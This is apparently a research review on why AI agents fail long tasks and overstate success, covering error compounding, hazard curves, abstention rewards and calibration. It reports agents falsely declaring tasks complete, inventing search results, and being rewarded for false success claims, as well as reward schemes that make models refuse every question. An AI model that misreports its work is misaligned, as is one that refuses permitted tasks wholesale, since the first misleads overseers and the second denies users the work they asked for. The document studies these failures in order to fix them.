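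Thinking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning reasons at length before it answers, did remove the effect. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation, or that reasoning anew in each turn reduces the influence of earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

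In this task a model can ignore its earlier answers because all the words it needs are still in its context. An agent that has overwritten a record can't ignore what it did, so the remedy may work less well outside such tests. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published descriptions of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% in the online shop WebShop and 48% in the simulated household ALFWorld. These estimates are weak evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it still can't do that step, not because it saw the earlier mistake.

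### Errors that persist and steps that get harder

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked separate parts of one task over 400 steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger one record at a time, numbering each record, adding two figures, and flagging any code that had appeared before. In 20 runs it never miscounted, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

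The rise in errors resembles the falling accuracy in the running-sum task, but here the late steps were also harder. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often in the second half than in the first. The increase came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which by design recurred only late in the ledger, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as repeats. By then the model had more codes to remember, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of a longer context.

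Serval then changed one of the model's own counts, at about step 100, so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new errors. It added one correctly each time, so each step looked right even though the count was still wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

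Accuracy can also drop before any mistake, even with thinking on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. In a pilot with 100 chains and eight runs at each length, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it went on to 48. Self-conditioning can't be the cause, since this measure also stops at the first mistake.

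The effect recurred on new chains and was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to about that of a short task.

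Long tasks can therefore make familiar steps harder without putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. Neither Zhao's chains nor Serval's ledger involved an agent using tools, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to agents.

### Recovering from mistakes

Agents also correct some of their mistakes, contrary to the assumption that they never do. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent trajectories on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. One agent booking a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" there, and recognised the problem in the next step.

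Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs half of its errors without using extra steps. Its chance of a lasting error per step is then 0.5%, and its 50% horizon is 138 steps instead of 69. The benefit varies a good deal between settings. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in the desktop tasks but 33% in the web tasks. However, the web tasks used a different model, and their records lacked screenshots, which might have revealed more recoveries.

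Duan and colleagues also conclude that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, which would be the opposite of self-conditioning. But their evidence is observational, and the pattern may arise because some types of error are easy to repair every time.

Whether a model points out an error depends partly on where the error appears. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely reject a wrong claim in their own reasoning, but often reject the same words when they are labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Relabelling led to more explicit corrections but did not make final answers more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

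If mistakes in an agent's history cause further mistakes, cleaning up the history might prevent them. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using 319 planning tasks in which an agent had just entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured how many of the next two or three entries needing attention the new model got right.

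When they edited the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the new model got 44% of these entries right. With the original history, including the mistake, it got 50%. With a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, it got 66%, compared with 51% with an equally long note that contained no information.

In the running-sum task, a wrong answer exists only in the conversation, so deleting it from the history eliminates the error. A wrong entry in a plan remains even if the history is edited, and the agent needs information about it. *Feedback That Backfires (2026)* describes the same trade-off for small models, which tend to repeat a call that has just failed. Clearing the history removes the call they would copy, but also the information about why it failed.

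An agent may also have no sign that anything is wrong. Agents declared 1,074 tasks finished in the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their planning tasks. In 393 of the 1,074, the plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set.

### How success falls with task length

These experiments change one thing at a time in small tasks. Other researchers have tried to infer what happens inside long tasks from overall success rates. Most of them use data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

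Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard: if it has not failed yet, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with the time horizon as its half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

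Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second, and the decline is steeper for humans.

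In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposes instead that long tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain a very hard subtask. In his model, the agent and the task each draw random numbers, and longer tasks get more draws. The agent succeeds if it draws the largest number. For a task of length t and an agent with time horizon h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + t/h). This is a log-logistic curve, the type METR fits, with a slope of 1. For the AI models in METR's data at the time, the fitted slopes ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1.

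The table compares the three curves for an agent with a time horizon of one hour. With t in hours, the chance of success is 0.5^t under a constant hazard, 0.5^(t^0.6) under the Weibull curve, and 1/(1 + t) under Hilton's.

| Curve | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 63% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
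| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 67% | 33% | 20% | 36 seconds |

At four hours, the constant-hazard curve gives a success rate less than a third of that given by the other two curves, which are almost identical. At 99% reliability, the time horizons from those two curves differ by a factor of 12. This factor depends on the slopes, and Ord finds a factor of 20 between the Weibull and log-logistic fits. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

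The choice of curve affects confidence even on easy tasks. Someone who trusts the log-logistic curve would give this agent a 99% chance of succeeding at a 36-second task. If the Weibull curve is right, the chance is 96%, so failures are about four times as common as expected.

### What the curves can't show

A falling hazard in the overall data doesn't mean that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, which looks like a steeply falling hazard even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that neither a log-logistic nor a Weibull curve can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

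Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. In this example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. The two rates match whenever each task has a constant hazard and difficulty doesn't depend on task length. If the hazard fell during tasks, two one-hour runs would both succeed less often than one two-hour run, and if it rose, more often.

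Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the leading models in the data, the results pointed to a rising one. But the method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In Zhao's arithmetic chains, the start of a task gets harder when the task is longer. METR's data therefore don't settle whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on.

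Differences in task difficulty also weaken some apparent evidence about retries. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) examined a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts in the agent's context, and estimates that these make errors 7.1 times as common. But if the agent can't solve some of the tasks, retries would add little even with a clean context. Yang reports a similar shortfall for another agent that started afresh on each attempt, and attributes it to differences in task difficulty.

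In Hilton's model, an agent can fail a long task without having created an unfamiliar situation for itself. One hard subtask decides the outcome, and the agent would fail that subtask even if it were given separately, so its earlier actions don't explain the failure. Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail on easier subtasks, and Ord's constant hazard model leaves out recovery. Ord's reply suggests combining the two models, so that the agent must pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty. None of these models includes an effect of the agent's mistakes on later steps, yet they fit METR's data reasonably well. Better evidence for such an effect comes from experiments that edit an agent's history.

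### Why an agent may overrate the whole task

None of these studies asked agents how confident they were, so any link between their results and confidence is an inference. An agent that is as confident of completing the whole task as it is of completing each step will overestimate its chance of success.

Multiplying the chances of success is not enough to correct this. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step chains. If the next 24 steps were just as hard, it would complete about 76% of the 48-step chains. Zhao's figures imply that it completed at most 22%. (The success rate on all 48 steps was 49.5 points below the rate at which two runs of the same chain both got the first 24 steps right, which can't exceed the 71.6% of single runs that got those steps right.) A forecast based on the short tasks would be at least 54 points too high for the long ones, even though it was accurate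 for the short ones.

An agent that can recover from its mistakes may instead underestimate its chance of success. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 99% chance each, multiplying gave a 37% chance of success, but if the agent repairs half of its errors, the true chance is 61%. To forecast well, it would have to know how often it recovers, and it can't rely on noticing every error. Serval's model kept counting from a wrong number without making another mistake, so a review of its last 50 steps would have shown only correct additions. An agent might still notice other signs that its approach has stopped working, such as a long series of failed calls.

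Researchers could test this view directly by asking an agent to forecast its success on a short task and on a longer one that begins with the same steps. If its forecasts fell as steeply as its success rate, length would explain why it fails but not why it is overconfident.

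## The view that training and grading reward confident completion

On this view, agents report success too readily because training and tests pay for finished work and pay nothing for admitting doubt.

The best-known version of this argument is about language models that answer questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain separately why a model lacks the right date and why it gives a date anyway.

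### Why base models make errors

A base model is a language model after pretraining, when it has learned only to match the distribution of a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Training on a million birthdays doesn't help a model work out another person's, so it can reliably state a birthday only if the text contained it.

The number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, to training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in that text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern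 people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. Such text usually gives a date, so a model that matches it also gives one, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

In their theorem, the base model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training statements. With s = 0.2, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the floor is 18%.

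The last term, δ, measures a simple kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it gives high probability and how often the training text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large. Hallucination therefore results from matching the training text, and later training could in principle remove it.

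This half of the argument is about missing data, so it supports the coverage view at least as much as the reward view. It doesn't explain why models still guess after developers have trained them to be helpful and truthful.

### Why grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model's best guess, with probability p of being right, earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests.

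Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points.

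Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 test questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. The table compares two ways of taking the test.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Abstain on the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target so that one model can do well at every target, answering more questions at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher depends on the penalty.

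Telling existing models that wrong answers would be penalised had little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that abstaining would lose none. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. Newer models may respond better, but if they don't, rewriting benchmark instructions will change behaviour only once developers also train on the new scores.

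### From answers to agents

Developers often train agents with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer or state passes a check and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't allow for tasks that can't be done. If a necessary tool is down, for example, an honest report of failure scores 0. A false report of success also scores 0 if the check detects it, but scores 1 if it doesn't. If the check misses one false success in 20, falsely claiming success scores 0.05 on average. An agent given an impossible task therefore never scores lower by lying than by reporting failure, and sometimes scores higher.

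Training can discourage honest reports of failure even when the grading is perfectly accurate. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average. Every attempt at an impossible task scores 0, so the outcome reward doesn't change how the agent handles such tasks. But when a task is feasible, giving up scores lower than succeeding, so training makes the agent give up less often. The agent may then become less likely to give up on impossible tasks too.

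The usual way of preparing training data makes this worse. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, removed the questions their model always failed in a trial run, because these contribute little to learning. This saves computing time but also removes most of the cases in which giving up is right.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on solvable mathematics problems cut some models' refusals of unanswerable ones by more than 80%. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 2% of the unanswerable problems in the paper's own test set. These models used no tools, but agents show similar behaviour. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, the agent that noticed that a tool wasn't working and still made up a distance had also been trained with a reward for correct answers.

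In a more recent test of search agents, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions and deleted the passages that answered them from a Wikipedia index. When the search tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results, instead of returning irrelevant passages, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 14% to 94%. Search-R1, an agent whose training rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, still abstained less than 1% of the time. It searched more often and then answered. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned, in one case after four no-results messages in a row.

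This comparison fits the reward view, but Search-R1 also differs from Qwen3-8B in its base model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on only 3% of questions after the same message, seemingly for a different reason. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. Under right-or-wrong grading, this earns 39 points per 100 questions, while obeying the message earns none. With the ordinary search tool, a system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised their abstention rate to 17%.

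### Paying for abstention

If false completion happens because training doesn't reward saying "I don't know", adding that reward should reduce it. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" only on these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 90% of the unanswerable test problems, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Its refusal rate on factual questions with no known answer rose from 9% to 99%, although the training contained only mathematics.

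The improvement came with a drop in accuracy, from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a competition for older students. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed, refusing 1% of the unanswerable test problems. The new problems also introduced an unfamiliar situation and a new reward at the same time, so the experiment can't show which one caused the improvement.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles that all had solutions, changing only the reward. A right answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with λ = t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got fewer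 than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar tradeoff on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and it still answered 87.6% of problems correctly. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems. These results favour the reward view because the models became more selective without being trained on any unsolvable problems.

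Training can also fail completely. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles was 97% partway through training, then fell back to 10%.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) takes a related approach, giving a model a fixed reward for abstaining at any point in its reasoning. The size of the reward controls how often the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues found fixed rewards hard to set for search agents. When they trained an agent from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

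GRPO probably contributes to this collapse, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose 15 attempts are wrong and one is a refusal worth 0.05. After this division, the refusal is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, just as a lone correct answer worth 1 would be. Even a tiny reward for refusing can therefore have a large effect while the agent still fails most questions.

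Agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's successful runs did not collapse. A refusal reward of 0.2 raised their precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) from 56% to 65%, but their accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 49%.

Zhang and colleagues then tied the refusal reward to the difficulty of the question. They estimated the agent's chance of success, p, on each training question and set the basic refusal reward at 1 − p^γ. The exponent γ, which they call "courage", lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above about 25%. The method also lowers the refusal reward if the agent refuses too often and raises it if the agent refuses too seldom. With γ = 0.2, precision reached 66% and accuracy fell only to 53%, both better than with the fixed refusal reward of 0.2.

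### Rewarding accurate confidence

Paying for abstention makes a model choose between answering and admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let it do both. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model answers and then states a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

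The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score is again (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest at q = p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, 0.27 if it is 90% and 0.20 if it is 100%.

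The Brier score alone rewards a model for stating its true probability of being correct, but the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If its answer has probability p of being correct and it reports p honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. With the correctness term, the best expected reward is p², so an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

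The loophole remains under some proper scoring rules. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model that reports its true chance p of being right receives an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.19 when the answer has an even chance of being right, but 0 when it is certainly wrong. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it.

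Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which takes two supporting paragraphs to answer. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the amount of missing information varied. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and with a model trained on correctness alone. The last column averages results on six other question sets, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

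| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which rescaling the confidences afterwards would not have done. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was again almost the same. On the other question sets, training with the correctness reward left the model worse calibrated than it was before that training, as the reward view predicts.

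The two trained models saw the same kind of data, so situations missing from that data can't easily explain the difference between them. But the RLCR model practised stating its confidence throughout training, while the researchers asked the other model for its confidence only after training, so some of the gain may come from practice. Asking the second model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, but a fairer control would be a model that practised stating confidence without a reward for accuracy.

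For an agent, this reward would have an advantage over rewarding abstention, because it would encourage honest confidence reports without rewarding the agent for giving up. On an impossible task, stating 0% confidence scores 0 and stating 90% scores −0.81. The agent can still try its best and report that it probably failed. Damani and colleagues' models answered single questions, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applies a Brier reward to the outcome of whole agent tasks.

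### Objections

Critics of abstention rewards worry most that models will abstain too often, and the collapses to constant refusal show that the risk is real. It may be greater for agents than for models that answer questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has used its tools, and that some actions can't be undone. An agent may therefore need to start a task and then stop before it takes an irreversible action. The benchmark pairs tasks that call for action with tasks that call for abstention and scores the two together, so an agent can't do well by always refusing.

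In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on tasks with failing tools. In some of these tasks they blocked every route to success, so the right response was to stop and hand over to a person. They chose not to reward stopping because they feared that agents would stop too soon, and relied instead on written rules and exposure to impossible tasks. They left impossible tasks out of their main evaluation because the existing benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping correctly.

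A second difficulty is that Kalai and colleagues' remedy depends on the people who run benchmarks, who have little reason to change. A new scoring rule makes old results hard to compare, and people can dispute any choice of penalty. Developers also have a reason not to change. In the earlier example, a developer whose model learned to abstain on the 40 hard questions would see its score fall from 69 to 57 on an ordinary leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary target is fair if the question states it. This answers the complaint about fairness but gives no one a reason to go first. Developers can, however, change their own training rewards without waiting for benchmarks to change.

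The most serious objection is that a reward acts only on situations that occur in training. An agent that learned perfect calibration on complete tables would still be confident when a tool silently returned half a table, because training never penalized that mistake. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with this limit.

### An experiment to separate rewards from coverage

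Most of the evidence so far does not separate the two explanations. When Lv and colleagues added fatal errors to their training data, each new run also showed refusal as the right response. Researchers could separate the explanations by training four groups of agents from the same model, independently varying whether the training includes infeasible tasks and whether abstention earns credit.

Two groups would train only on feasible tasks, and the other two would train on a mix in which a fifth of the tasks were infeasible. In each pair, one group would receive a reward of 0.2 for reporting that a task can't be done, whether or not this was true, and the other would receive nothing for it. All four groups should start with a few demonstrations of such reports, because an agent that never makes them can't discover that they are rewarded.

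Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from an infeasible task that gives no credit. Researchers should therefore first train all groups to predict what the tools will return in their own tasks, much as Chen, Zhu and colleagues did with puzzles. Agents in the second pair would then learn to recognize a dead end without learning how to respond to it.

The test would use new infeasible tasks, each paired with a feasible version. The outcome to compare is the refusal rate on the infeasible tasks minus the rate on the feasible versions, so an agent that refuses indiscriminately scores zero.

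| Training | Prediction if missing situations are the cause | Prediction if rewards are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks, no credit | Low | Low |
| Infeasible tasks added, no credit | High | Low |
| Feasible tasks, credit | Low | High |
| Infeasible tasks added, credit | High | High |

If only the last group did well, both ingredients would be necessary.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design by varying unanswerable questions and refusal rewards in separate experiments. Among agents first trained on successful runs, making 30% of the training questions unanswerable produced a refusal rate of only 1.8%, while a refusal reward of 0.2 produced 24%. This supports the reward view. But among agents trained from scratch, the same share of unanswerable questions produced a refusal rate of 52%. That condition probably included some credit for abstaining, because a right-or-wrong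 reward can teach refusal directly only if it counts refusal as the right answer to an unanswerable question. They also measured refusals on ordinary benchmark questions and never combined the two changes.

The four groups could also face a fault absent from their training, such as a table cut short without an error message. If the agents trained with both the rewards and the added tasks handled dead tools correctly but still treated the shortened table as complete, the training would have fixed only the failures that someone had thought to include.

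## How to measure calibration when conditions change

Testing agents on a fault absent from their training complicates measurement, because a calibration score describes a model on one population of tasks. Suppose an agent predicts an 80% chance of success on every run, but succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones. On a benchmark with three short tasks for every long one, it succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If a company gives the same agent three long tasks for every short one, its success rate falls to 60% and its ECE rises to 0.20.

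If an agent stated 90% confidence on short tasks and 50% on long ones, and succeeded at those rates, it would stay calibrated on any mixture of the two. It would become miscalibrated if it began failing long tasks more often, for example because a tool started dropping rows.

Calibration can worsen even when the success rate stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show this with a small example in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, which studies language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. A judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance, and both probabilities are accurate. On new tasks the pattern reverses, so answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time and answers rated 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half of all answers are still correct, but the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.5.

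### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct a model's confidence after training. It divides the log-odds of the stated confidence, c, by a constant, T, to give a new confidence, c′:

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = (1/T) · ln(c/(1 − c)).

With T = 2, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. A T below 1 moves estimates away from 50%. Developers choose T using labelled runs, meaning runs whose outcomes they know. They pick the value that gives the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). No T can move an estimate across 50%, so the method can't turn 73% into 35%. Platt scaling can do this because it adds a second constant that shifts all the log-odds up or down.

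*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the standard historical demonstration that such corrections can fail. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) summarizes it as showing that calibration worsened under shift even where models kept some of their accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under moderate shift.

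Lehmann and colleagues found the same problem in current models that classify satellite images. They fitted T on 400 clean images from each dataset and then added artificial clouds. On clean images, the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.03. At the third of five cloud levels, their ECE was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Average accuracy across all models fell from 84% to 34%. T could not correct for this drop because the clean images used to fit it contained no information about how far confidence should fall under clouds.

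Temperature scaling can also make a model more confident in its errors. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which raised the models' confidence in their wrong predictions, and the ECE did not consistently improve.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting reuses labelled runs from the old conditions, but counts each one according to how common runs like it are in the new conditions. The weight of a run with trajectory x is

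w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The weighted average of any loss over old runs then equals, in expectation, the average loss over new runs. This requires that the chance of success given the trajectory, p(y|x), stays the same, and that every kind of run that occurs under the new conditions also occurs under the old ones.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a classifier that learns to tell new runs from old ones can estimate their ratio without knowing which runs succeeded. If it gives a run the probability k(x) of being new, and a share ρ of its training runs were new, the estimated weight is

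w(x) = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) · k(x)/(1 − k(x)).

Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled runs contain a truncated read, but 20% of runs in the new conditions do. The weights are 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the truncated runs and 0.8/0.99 = 0.81 for the rest, so the effective sample size is 215, although all the information about truncated reads still comes from ten runs.

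If none of the labelled runs contains a truncated read, the weight for such runs would be 0.2/0, which is undefined, and reweighting the other runs cannot replace the missing ones. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence on every run and succeeds on 90% of ordinary runs but only 10% of truncated ones. In the new conditions, where 20% of runs have a truncated read, it succeeds 74% of the time. The weighted estimate of its success rate remains 90%, and if all the old runs get equal weights, the effective sample size is still the full 1,000.

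Afrin and Shihab observed this failure with eight judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarization. Their classifier usually separated the old tasks from the new ones without error, so the two sets had no measurable overlap. After they capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, and the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The Brier score on the new tasks was 0.362 with or without weighting. In an artificial test where the sets overlapped, weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, so a faulty implementation can't explain the result. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if old and new runs are hard to tell apart.

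Long trajectories make overlap harder to achieve. A trajectory's probability is a product over its steps, and so is its weight. Suppose a tool's fault rate doubles from 1% to 2% per step, independently at each step. The expected effective sample size is about 37% of the number of runs when runs have 100 steps, and 0.7% when they have 500. A thousand labelled runs of 500 steps would have an effective sample size of about seven, even though those runs contain many faults.

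### Base-rate correction

Under label shift, where only the success rate changes, a simpler correction is enough. If π_old and π_new are the two success rates, the correction multiplies the odds of each forecast by

r = [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

In the earlier example of the bugs that a company's engineers gave up on, the success rate falls from 50% to 20%, so r is 0.25. A forecast of 95% then becomes 83%, 80% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 20%.

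Adjusting forecasts for a shift requires knowing or estimating the new success rate. An algorithm can estimate it from the spread of unlabelled forecasts, but only if the shift is of the assumed kind. When Afrin and Shihab changed only the share of correct answers, this method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, compared with 0.173 when they supplied the true rate. When they moved judges between real task types, the method gave a worse Brier score than the judges' unadjusted forecasts in 49% of cases.

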